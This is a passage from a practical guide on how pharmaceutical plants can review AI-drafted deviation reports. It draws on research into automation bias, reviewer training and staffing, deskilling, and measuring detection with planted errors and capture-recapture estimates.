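> On 12 May the temperature in tank 3 passed the 25°C limit at 14:10 and peaked at 29°C. The excursion lasted 12 minutes. A worn cooling-water valve caused it, and maintenance replaced the valve that afternoon. The assay result met the specification, so the excursion did not affect product quality.

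It reads well, and each sentence links to a real record. The table separates its claims and adds a final row from the completeness list.

| Claim | Kind | What the source contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The temperature passed 25°C at 14:10 and peaked at 29°C | Observation | Temperature log: above 25°C from 14:10, highest reading 29°C at 14:19 | Supported |
| The excursion lasted 12 minutes | Observation | Linked alarm log: alarm on from 14:14 to 14:26. Temperature log: above 25°C until 14:30 | Wrong: it lasted 20 minutes |
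| Maintenance replaced the valve that afternoon | Observation | Work order, 16:40: "Fitted new valve. Old seat worn." | Supported |
| The worn valve caused the excursion | Conclusion | The same work order, which doesn't mention temperature or cooling | Unsupported |
| The assay result met the specification | Observation | Laboratory report: 99.1%, limits 95% to 105% | Supported |
| The excursion did not affect product quality | Conclusion | The same laboratory report, which covers only the amount of active ingredient | Unsupported |
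| *Not in the draft:* result of the microbial test | Required item | Site procedure requires the test after any excursion above 25°C. No result in the laboratory database | Missing |

The wrong duration is easy to overlook because a reviewer who opens the link will find 12 minutes in the alarm log. The alarm goes off at 28°C, so the log shows how long the tank was above 28°C, not how long it was above its limit. Software that uses a fixed rule to calculate the duration from the temperature log would not have made this error.

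The unsupported cause comes from merging an observation with a conclusion. The work order shows that the valve was worn, but a valve can wear for months without overheating a tank. To find evidence for this cause, the investigator could look for a drop in cooling-water flow just before 14:10, or test the old valve if maintenance still has it.

A table made only from the draft's sentences would not have shown the missing test. The draft also makes the reviewer less likely to look for it, because the assay seems to settle the question of quality. A corrected draft would say that the excursion lasted 20 minutes, that maintenance found a worn valve, that nobody has yet established the cause, and that there is no record of the required microbial test. It would be less satisfying to read, but the investigator would know what to do next.

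### Warning signs

Some faults in a linked draft are visible before anyone checks every row:

- A link opens the right document, but the passage doesn't support the claim. This is the most deceptive fault, because a reviewer who only tests whether links work will pass it.
- A link leads to a 40-page report instead of a line in it. The reviewer has to do the search herself, and under pressure she may not.
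- The number matches, but it measures something else, such as the time an alarm was on.
- Several links lead back to one record, or to a summary that the drafting tool wrote. Their agreement adds no evidence.
- One record supports a claim that something did not happen. "No other batches were affected" needs a search of the production schedule, with the dates and equipment it covered.
- The checker reports no problems but doesn't list the claims it examined.
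- Report after report contains no "not found" statements. Factory records usually have gaps, so the tool may be filling them.

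## Organising reviewers, their time and their training

Even when every claim in a draft links to a source, a reviewer has to open the links and recognise when something is wrong. A manager has to choose that reviewer, decide when she sees the draft and whether a colleague also checks it, and give her enough time. Experiments provide evidence on most of these decisions, and some common measures, such as a second signature, do less than managers may expect.

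### Who should review

The reviewer should be able to write the document herself from the source records. Purolea's owner had the authority to approve procedures, but she didn't know enough to notice that they lacked a validation plan. Knowledge makes reviewers less likely to accept an AI's mistakes, but they still accept some, as the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues showed. A factory could require anyone who reviews AI-drafted deviation reports to have recently written some without AI.

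A reviewer also has to be free to reject a draft, which takes more than formal authority. If approving a report takes one signature, but rejecting it takes a form, a meeting and an argument with the production manager whose batch is waiting, doubtful reports will tend to go through. The company can make rejection easier by letting her return a draft with a one-line reason, such as "No source for the cause", and by having someone other than the production manager assess her work.

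The investigator who prompted the tool should read the draft first, since she knows the case best. She shouldn't be its only reader, because she may already believe the explanation she asked the tool to write up.

### Judging before reading the draft

A reviewer who first reads in the draft that a worn valve caused a temperature excursion will look at the log with a valve in mind. She could instead look at the records and form her own view before she opens the draft. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think while deciding. Checklists are another example.

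Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave advice that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then change their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

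When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its advice from the start followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the forcing steps, those figures were 48% and 27%. People without AI got 49% right on the same questions, so the forcing steps recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, people did about equally well with and without the forcing steps. The three steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment is not evidence that answering first works better than waiting half a minute.

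Participants found the versions with forcing steps more complex, and they tended to do better against wrong advice with the designs they liked and trusted less. If a manager lets reviewers choose the screen they prefer, they may well choose the one that protects them least from wrong advice. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can add to people's mental load and make their work worse.

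Those participants were paid online to choose ingredients, a very different task from professional review. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists, who each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image, and eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing them. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its results from the start agreed 71% of the time, and those who diagnosed first agreed 65% of the time.

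Recording a diagnosis first made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings where the correct answer was least in dispute, the group that judged first was more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). The AI was more accurate than either group, so agreeing with it less often did not improve accuracy overall. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so judging first took no extra time.

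The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI. They also rated the AI less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Judging first can therefore lead reviewers to trust their own first impression instead of the AI. A factory would gain most from having reviewers judge first where their first impression is likely to be better than the draft. That is plausible for the cause of an excursion or the list of tests that should have followed it, but much less so for a temperature that fixed software copied from the log.

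In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people seven documents about water pollution and asked them to write an essay on whether a city should accept the polluter's offer. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a GPT-4o chatbot in the first third of that time, some in the last third, some throughout and some not at all.

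| Access to the chatbot | Essay score after 10 minutes | Essay score after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given 30 minutes did worse. Zhi and colleagues report in their abstract that early access impaired performance when people had enough time, but none of the differences between the 30-minute groups was statistically significant by itself. There is stronger evidence that the effect of access depends on the time available.

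In the 30-minute groups, people who had the chatbot throughout could also summarise fewer of the documents afterwards than people who worked without it (2.03 against 2.99), and they were worse at judging which sources to trust (34% right against 44%). They seem to have learned less about the evidence, which would make it harder to notice when a draft misstates it. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so they may not have noticed any loss. However, they were writing rather than reviewing, and Zhi and colleagues found no errors in what the chatbot said about the documents when they tested it.

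*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a formal rule that accountants record a conclusion, the main evidence for it and their confidence in it before the software shows them a language model's output. The paper calls the effect on reliance "an open behavioral question", because the step might make accountants stick to a wrong first answer.

Before opening the draft of the mixing-tank report, the reviewer could spend ten minutes with the temperature log, the batch record and the completeness list. She would note how long the tank was too warm, what probably caused it, which other batches it might have affected and which tests should have followed. Where her notes and the draft disagree, she should go back to the record, because Fogliato's study of radiologists shows how easily people keep their first answer. If the record doesn't settle the cause, an engineer should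 look at it. In a week with 40 reports, the ten minutes add up to almost seven hours.

### Adding a second reviewer

Companies often respond to a missed error by requiring another signature. If two reviewers each find 35% of the errors and miss errors independently of each other, together they find 1 − 0.65², or about 58%. But each may relax because the other is checking too. If that reduces each reviewer's detection rate to 19%, together they find about 34%, no more than one careful reviewer would find alone.

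Experiments with crews give little support for requiring a second reviewer's signature. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared pairs of students with students working alone on a simulated flight with an automated aid. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions. In 2001 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 48 professional pilots and found that automation bias also occurred in crews.

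Those crews worked side by side, whereas document reviewers usually work one after the other. Dietlind Cymek and Dietrich Manzey studied that arrangement in 2022, using a simulated quality check of chemical products. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) summarises the result. When second checkers saw that the first checker made almost no errors, they checked less and less often, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone. A quality unit that receives reports after a careful production department has read them is in much the same position.

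*Lean back or lean in?* describes a further experiment, in which the first checker was a robot. The 42 students looked for scratches, cracks and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. The images were blurred except for a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the computer could record where they looked. About half the students worked alone. The others received boards on which an industrial robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the session, then missed five in the last quarter.

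Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups took their time and said they had made a considerable effort. Both also uncovered almost the whole of each board, so they would have looked equally thorough in a log of mouse movements. Most likely, the students with the robot moved the square over the defects but paid less attention to what it showed, much as some of Manzey's students opened the right readings without taking them in.

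The robot was still worth having, because it marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the pair probably found more than a person would have alone. But the second check caught less than its designers would have assumed. The participants were students in a laboratory, which Cymek considers the study's main limitation, according to Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*. People slack off less when they know someone is watching, so the effect could be larger at work.

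People tend to make less effort on a shared task than when working alone, which psychologists call social loafing. The effect is stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the other person performs well and when one person's work duplicates the other's. A second reviewer signing the same report usually works under all three conditions. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) addresses this danger.

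A manufacturer could give its reviewers different jobs. A process engineer could check the cause and the list of affected batches, while a quality reviewer compares the figures with their records and works through the completeness list. Each would sign for her own part, so that it is clear who was responsible for a missed error. Some documents may justify two complete checks. The second reviewer should then work without seeing the first one's comments or knowing whether she approved the draft, since people checked less partly because they knew a colleague had been careful.

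### Answering for accuracy or for speed

Holding people accountable can reduce their errors, depending on what they have to answer for. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick had 181 students fly a simulated flight with an imperfect aid. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which part of it they had to justify. Students who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors, but those who had to answer for their speed did not.

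This seems to conflict with the 1998 experiment, in which telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. The pilots may already have felt as responsible as they could, or they may not have believed that an experimenter's interview mattered. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

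Factories can easily make reviewers answer for speed without intending to. A weekly chart of reports closed per reviewer has this effect, as does a manager who asks about late reports but never about wrong ones. Accuracy is harder to ask about because nobody knows how many errors a reviewer missed. A supervisor can still pick one approved report a week and ask the reviewer to explain how she knows the cause and where she checked for other affected batches. Reviewers should know beforehand that these conversations will happen, but not which report will come up. If the conversations lead to punishment, reviewers will learn to defend their work instead of admitting what they missed, so it is better to treat them as routine.

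### Training that includes failures

Warning people about automation errors has had limited success in experiments. Skitka's students made commission errors even after she had warned them that the aid could be wrong. In the 2000 experiment with pairs, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. In the 2001 experiment, neither this kind of training nor on-screen reminders to verify the automation had any effect on the professional pilots. A slide about automation bias in annual training costs little but is unlikely to change much.

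Letting trainees experience the automation's errors works better than only warning them that it can fail. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 engineering students on the simulated spacecraft life-support system. All of them were told that the diagnostic aid could fail, but only some met wrong diagnoses during the training. Those students later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. In Manzey's later experiment, students who had met one earlier failure were also much less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

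The benefit may be limited to the kind of failure that people have experienced. In a 2008 companion study, Bahner, Manzey and a colleague found that exposing trainees to faults for which the aid raised no alarm did not make them check its diagnoses more closely. Similarly, practising on drafts that omit a test might not help a factory reviewer catch a wrong cause, or vice versa. Nobody seems to have tested this with documents, but including both kinds of error in the practice drafts is an easy precaution.

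For a practice session, a trainer could take ten old deviation reports from the same site and add errors to four of them. One might give the duration from the wrong log, another might state a cause that the cited work order doesn't support, and another might leave out a second batch. The trainee reviews all ten as she would at work. The trainer then shows her what she missed, with the record open beside the draft. This feedback matters because everyday review never provides it.

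It isn't clear how long the effects of such training last. In Manzey's simulation, trust in the aid returned to normal after about 20 correct diagnoses, although participants were still checking more than usual. A reviewer can read that many correct drafts in a few days. Repeating the exercise every few months, and after each change of model, seems reasonable.

Training also can't replace steps taken during the review itself. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which checklists, pauses and similar steps at the moment of diagnosis improved doctors' accuracy more than teaching them about biases did.

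### Working out the hours

None of this helps a reviewer who doesn't have time to check. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests that when a task demands more than people can process, they may rely on a model's output without properly verifying it. This argument is based on general limits on human thinking, but it fits what managers can see when a queue grows.

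Suppose a plant produces 40 AI-drafted reports a week, and timed trials show that a proper review takes 45 minutes. The plant needs 30 hours of review a week. If the manager has set aside only 10, each report gets 15 minutes. The reviewers can't both follow the procedure and keep to the schedule, and other people will notice a late report but not a rushed review.

Lijo's search formula gives a rough idea of the effect. If each draft contains an average of 1.2 errors, as in the earlier example, and finding an error takes an average of 20 minutes, a reviewer with 45 minutes finds about 89% of the errors and one with 15 minutes finds 53%. The table compares these two arrangements with two others, assuming that eight of the 40 reports concern events that could harm patients.

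| Arrangement | Review hours a week | Errors left in all 40 reports | Errors left in the eight serious reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes for every report | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| 15 minutes for every report | 10 | 23 | 4.5 |
| 45 minutes for serious reports, 7.5 for the rest | 10 | 27 | 1 |
| 15 minutes for every report, with checks twice as fast | 10 | 11 | 2 |

Concentrating review time on the serious reports leaves more errors overall but far fewer where they matter most. This works only if someone can tell which reports are serious before reading them closely, and that judgement should not rest on the draft. If the drafting tool rated a serious deviation as minor, the report could get only 7.5 minutes of review. Faster checks help with every report, which is another reason to link claims to their records.

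The 15-minute figures are probably optimistic, because the formula assumes that a hurried reviewer searches as efficiently as an unhurried one and just stops sooner. A hurried reviewer is also unlikely to spend ten of her 15 minutes with the records before opening the draft, and doing so might not help. In Zhi's experiment, the people who had only 10 minutes and got the chatbot last wrote the worst essays.

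The plant in this example has enough staff time to cover the missing 20 hours. In the earlier invented figures, an investigator takes 240 minutes to write a report by hand and 15 minutes to produce an AI draft, which saves 150 hours a week over 40 reports. The investigators' department gains those hours, but the extra checking falls on the quality unit, which may have had no say in buying the tool. Whoever approves the purchase should give the quality unit some of the saved time, for example by assigning an experienced investigator to review colleagues' reports two or three days a week.

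Staffing exactly for the average is not enough either. If the plant provides 30 hours and a bad week brings 50 reports, ten are left over, and an ordinary week has no spare hours to clear them. The company should decide beforehand how to handle such a backlog, for example by paying for overtime, letting reports close late, or stopping AI drafting until the queue is back to normal. Otherwise reviewers will spend less time on each report, and the change won't be visible in the records.

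Long sessions are a separate risk. In the single-failure experiment, people with several tasks were more likely to miss the failure when it came towards the end. Regular breaks are sensible, but no study seems to have established how many AI-drafted documents a person can review well in a day.

### Keeping the ability to write

A reviewer who can write a report unaided in 2026 may not be able to in 2031 if she has only approved drafts in between. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process control, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill and a detailed knowledge of the process, and people lose both if they don't use them. Bainbridge noted that operators of early automated plants had learned by running them by hand, but their successors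 would not have that experience. Operators get less practice as automation improves, so the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training.

Her argument also applies to reports. Today's reviewers notice a missing microbial test because they once had to order such tests and write up the results. A graduate who joins a factory where AI drafts every report may never have done either.

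The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

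The study was observational, so other explanations are possible. The researchers allowed for patients' age and sex, but the two groups could have differed in other ways. They did not include doctors who had never used the AI, whose detection rate might also have fallen that winter. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed to the centres' workload, which rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The doctors may have been tired or rushed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill after more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the AI was responsible, the doctors may have become less attentive when nothing marked the growths for them, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

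The colonoscopy result is therefore a reason for concern, but not proof that AI erodes expertise. Looking for growths on a screen also differs from investigating why a tank overheated. *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a review of the question, "The Deskilling Effect", in 2026. In Manzey's experiment, the only skill that declined was stabilising the system by hand, and only among students whose aid had done it for them.

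Writing a deviation report by hand gives investigators practice in putting events in order, finding the gaps and deciding what the evidence supports. Reviewers need the same abilities to judge a draft, so a factory with a dependable drafting tool still needs people who have them, even if it may no longer need people who write well. If investigators still do that work themselves and the model only words their findings, they probably keep most of the skill. If the model also proposes the sequence of events and the cause, they may lose it.

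The plant could keep one report in ten to be written by hand. With 40 reports a week and eight investigators, each investigator would write one by hand every two weeks. By the earlier figures, a handwritten report takes 290 minutes including review and corrections, and an AI-drafted one with a 45-minute review takes about 75. Four handwritten reports would therefore take about 14 extra hours a week, a small part of the 150 hours the tool saves in drafting. One in ten is a guess, since nobody has measured how much practice investigators need to maintain the skill.

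The company should pick at random which reports investigators write without AI, leaving out the most urgent, because investigators would probably choose the easy ones. Newcomers should write more of these reports, and finish a set number before reviewing any AI drafts. The company could also use the reports to measure how many errors its own people make, and writing them would keep the plant able to investigate deviations when the drafting tool is down.

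## Testing whether the review works

A plant can link every claim to its record, train its reviewers and give them enough hours, and still not know how many errors they catch. A signature shows only that a named person approved a report at a certain time. An audit trail, the automatic log of who opened or changed a record, shows that a reviewer opened the temperature log, but as Manzey's students demonstrated, she may not have taken in what it said. A policy shows only what managers want reviewers to do. To measure what reviewers catch, someone has to insert errors into the drafts and count how many the reviewers find.

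Medicines factories already test other staff this way. Inspectors who look for particles and cracks in vials of injectable medicine have to requalify every year. According to *Questions & Answers on Manual Visual Inspection (MVI)*, both the EU rules and the US Pharmacopeia call for a test with samples from the manufacturer's own library of defects, under worst-case conditions for inspection time, fatigue and difficulty. Slides by Shabushnig (2022) quote pharmacopoeia text that the inspection process itself needs qualification. *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)* warns that a test set has to represent how the real product behaves, and that passing shows performance only at the time of the test.

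The practice sessions with old deviation reports are the nearest equivalent for document reviewers. They show what a reviewer can find when she knows errors are there. Learning what she finds in her normal work requires planting errors in it.

### Planting errors step by step

1. **Choose the errors.** A coordinator from outside the review team collects errors that the drafting tool has really made. She sorts them by type (wrong figure, unsupported claim, missing content) and by seriousness, and decides how many of each to plant.
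2. **Make the test copies.** She copies a current AI draft into a separate test area and puts one error in the copy. The real draft goes to a different reviewer in the usual way. Someone who knows the process confirms that the planted statement is wrong and that the available records would expose it.
3. **Tell the staff.** Reviewers learn that the programme exists, what it is for and what happens to the results. They don't learn when a test will come or which drafts are tests.
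4. **Mix the copies into the queue.** A test copy should have the same layout, deadline and links as any other draft, and it should not always arrive on a Monday.
5. **Interrupt after the decision.** When the reviewer approves or returns the copy, the software reveals the test before it applies her signature or notifies anyone. It then shows her the planted error beside its source record.
6. **Withdraw the copy.** The coordinator removes it at once and accounts for every version of it.
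7. **Report the results by type.** The report gives the number planted and the number caught for each kind of error.

The coordinator should count an error as caught only if the reviewer identified it, not if she sent the copy back for another reason, such as a clumsy sentence. The coordinator should also count objections to correct statements, because otherwise a reviewer who questions everything will get a perfect score.

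The choice of planted errors can easily decide the result. In Lijo's test, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the figures wrongly taken from another company in the same brief, probably because each one left a visible duplicate. It caught between 44% and 67% of the other kinds of error. Lijo also warns that planted errors can make detection look better than it is. For example, "29°F" is easy to spot in a report that otherwise uses Celsius, so planting it would inflate the detection rate.

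### Keeping planted errors out of real records

Suppose the coordinator changes the tank's peak temperature from 29°C to 26°C in a test copy, the reviewer misses it, and the copy ends up in the batch file. The company has then deliberately put a false statement into an official record, which breaks the basic rule that records must be accurate, and someone may release the batch because of the altered temperature.

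A planted error can also affect real work in less obvious ways. A reviewer who catches it may call production and have a good batch held. A drafting tool that searches old reports for background may find the test copy months later and repeat its 26°C figure in a new draft.

Software should provide most of the safeguards that keep test drafts out of the official records, because people forget. The test area should have no connection to those records, and the system should block anyone from signing, filing, printing or e-mailing anything in it. The drafting tool's searches should also exclude it. A register should list each copy by number, with its planted error, its recipient and the time it was withdrawn, and a second person should check the register against the test area every week. If a copy is missing, the company should stop the programme, open a deviation and search the official records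 for the planted wording. The quality unit should approve all this in a written procedure, so that an inspector who finds a false draft can see why it exists.

Nobody should plant errors in a document that operators are working from. A company whose document system can't keep test copies apart from live documents should run practice sessions on a separate computer instead, and accept that the results will look better than those of everyday review.

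### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airports have used planted errors on a much larger scale. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, she has to examine the bag again without the added picture.

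In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million fictional threat images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more fictional threats also caught more real items. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. The study's size matters because an earlier study by other researchers had found such a link in one dataset but not in another.

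Screeners found the fictional threats more easily than the real ones, so a screener who catches 90% of the projected images should not expect to catch 90% of actual threats. Her score is still useful for comparing her with other screeners or with her own performance last year. The projected images may have been easier to find partly because some look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images could undermine the method. In earlier research, screeners thought about a third of one airport's images were unrealistic.

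Scores at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. They advise replacing the easy images when the average score approaches 90%. A factory coordinator should likewise keep writing new test errors, because reviewers will soon remember the one about the alarm log.

The number of tests each person needs is a bigger problem for a factory. Reliability here means the share of the differences between people's scores that comes from real differences in skill, with the rest due to luck. A reliability of 0.7 took about 100 images per screener while the average score was below 90%. That is enough for comparing groups, but decisions about individuals call for at least 0.8. If *r* is the reliability of one test, a test *k* times as long has a reliability of

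k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A factory that reviews 40 reports a week and plants errors at the airport's rate of 2.9% would use about 60 test copies a year, or 12 for each of five reviewers. If documents behaved like the airport's images, *k* would be 0.12 and the reliability of each reviewer's score about 0.22. A bonus or warning based on 12 copies would therefore depend mostly on luck. Some airports reward and penalise screeners on their scores, and the EU requires extra training for those below a threshold, but those screeners see hundreds of images. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling enough data and using a large, representative library of threats to judge individual screeners. Twelve test copies per reviewer are too few for that, so a factory should use its results to judge the review process as a whole.

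Screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume that a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it contains no projected image. A reviewer who questions something in a real draft should therefore never get a message saying that the draft is not a test.

### Why people miss what is rare

Airports plant threats partly because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the best-known experiment, in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

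Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They looked separately at how well people can tell a target from its surroundings and how much evidence they want before they report one. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to answer "present", a shift of 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell targets from their surroundings did not reliably change. Professional searchers showed no clear advantage over novices.

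The direction of this effect is well established, but its size is less certain. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which may mean that journals did not publish weak results. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data, and few experiments used targets as rare as 1 in 100.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how, in some circumstances, people get into the habit of pressing the "absent" button and press it too soon. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look at fewer objects when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues emphasize expectation, because the shift was larger when people got feedback after every image, which almost always confirmed that nothing was there. Document reviewers rarely get feedback, so the effect could be weaker for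 them than in the laboratory.

It also matters which errors are rare. In the earlier example of a 60-statement report with a 2% error rate, about 70% of drafts contain at least one error, so errors overall are common. But a wrongly stated cause that could lead to the release of a damaged batch may appear in only one report in a hundred. A reviewer might keep catching transposed digits but become quicker to assume that the stated cause is right. No study seems to have tested this with documents.

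*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to improve detection of rare targets, including slowing responses and having two people search together. Only one, a burst of frequent targets with feedback, raised detection, and it also raised false alarms.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) spread known targets through the task instead, much as an airport does. Students searched for a letter T or O among similar letters. In one experiment, the known targets raised detection of the other, rare targets from 68.0% to 75.6% without increasing false alarms. But when every known target was the same letter, students got no better at finding the other letter. Similarly, if a factory plants only wrong figures, its reviewers probably won't notice more missing tests.

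The benefit may also require more planted errors than a factory can practically use. In the first of these experiments, the known targets raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. One test copy in 35 changes a reviewer's expectations far less. It would at least show her that the tool is not uniformly reliable, and variable reliability did help people in the 1993 cockpit experiment. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting cases with known answers did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Buser and colleagues could not test for a benefit at their airport because they had no comparison group without projected threats. Planted errors are well worth using as a measurement, but a company shouldn't count on them to make reviewers more alert.

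### What 45 out of 60 means

Suppose the plant's reviewers catch 45 of the 60 errors planted in a year. The detection rate is 75%, but another 60 errors would probably have given a slightly different figure. If *p* is the share caught and *n* the number planted, a common formula for the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If reviewers catch the planted error in 45 of 60 copies, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 63% to 84%, so they could be missing anywhere from one error in six to more than one in three. Planting four times as many errors and catching 180 of 240 would narrow the range to between 69% and 80%. The calculation assumes that the results are independent of each other, so the true uncertainty is greater if, for example, one hurried reviewer received 30 of the 60 copies.

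The average may hide the result that matters most. The figures below are invented.

| Planted error | Caught | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| Unsupported cause | 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| Missing content | 11 of 20 | 55% | 34% to 74% |
| All | 45 of 60 | 75% | 63% to 84% |

This plant needs a better completeness list and has little reason to retrain people in comparing figures. It also shouldn't apply the 75% rate to its real drafts unless their errors come in the same proportions as in the test. If most of the tool's errors are omissions, the relevant rate is closer to 55%.

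Reviewers who catch all 20 serious errors in a test could still be missing up to about 14% of such errors, at 95% confidence. Lijo applies the same arithmetic to a company that wants to stop reviewing some kind of document because the drafts are so good. To show that no more than a share *q* of drafts contain an error, the company needs about 3 ÷ *q* audited drafts in a row without one. Showing that no more than one draft in 200 is faulty takes about 600 error-free drafts.

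### Estimating errors from two reviewers

Planting errors in drafts measures how well reviewers find the kinds of errors someone thought to plant. Having two reviewers separately check the same real drafts can give an estimate of the number of errors that nobody planted.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors in a batch of reports and a colleague finds 10, and 8 of them are the same. The colleague found 8 of the 12 errors known from the first reviewer, or two-thirds. If her 10 are also two-thirds of all the errors there are, the total is 15:

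12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

Together they found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different errors, so about one remains.

The formula underestimates the number of remaining errors if both reviewers tend to miss the same things. Suppose the reports contain 20 errors, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of the ten easy ones and a 20% chance of finding each of the ten hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 11 errors, and 8.5 of these are found by both, so together they find 13.5. The formula gives a total of about 14, which would leave fewer than one error unfound, when the true average is 6.5. In the extreme case, neither reviewer knows that the procedure requires a microbial test, so neither counts its absence as an error, however many times it is missing.

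Dividing the work causes the opposite mistake. If an engineer checks causes and a quality reviewer checks figures, they will find few of the same errors, and the formula will greatly overestimate the total. The formula is suitable only when both reviewers check everything and neither has seen the other's comments. Even then, a manager should treat the result as a minimum.

### Cheaper signals

Document systems produce several statistics about review at no extra cost, so managers naturally look at them first.

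| Signal | How it misleads | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | A slow reader may take nothing in, and good links make careful checks fast | Leave the report open over lunch |
| Share of drafts approved unchanged | It rises when drafts improve and also when reviewers stop checking | Change a comma in every report |
| Number of edits | Rewording a sentence counts as much as correcting a cause | Polish the style |
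| Errors found later | Most errors never surface, and the rest take months | Log the error as a new event and leave the old report alone |

These numbers are still useful at the extremes. A reviewer who approves a report with 60 checkable statements in four minutes has spent an average of four seconds on each, and can't have opened the records. If the share approved unchanged jumps from 40% to 90% in the month after a model update, the coordinator should plant more errors that month to find out why. Counting factual corrections separately from wording changes makes the edits more informative.

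Errors found later have the advantage of being real. In Europe, many should turn up in the yearly product review, which EMA's *Guidance on good manufacturing practice and good distribution practice* says should include complaints, returns, recalls and deviations. A low count may only mean that nobody compared those complaints with the old reports. A company can also look for errors by having someone check a random sample of approved reports against the source records. Lijo recommends doing such audits blind and including work done without AI. In a factory, the auditor would not know whether a person or a model wrote each report, and the company would learn which kind has more remaining errors.

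Gaming is a real risk in this industry. In its 2016 data on inspection deficiencies, the MHRA, the UK's medicines regulator, describes a company that closed at least eight overdue corrective actions the day before the inspectors arrived. The actions were between 59 and 242 days late, but a chart of open actions would no longer have shown them when the inspection began.

### When detection falls too low

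The company should set the lowest acceptable detection rate before it sees any results. It can calculate this rate from the number of errors it will tolerate in an approved report, using the formula for errors left. For deviation reports, the rate might be 80%.

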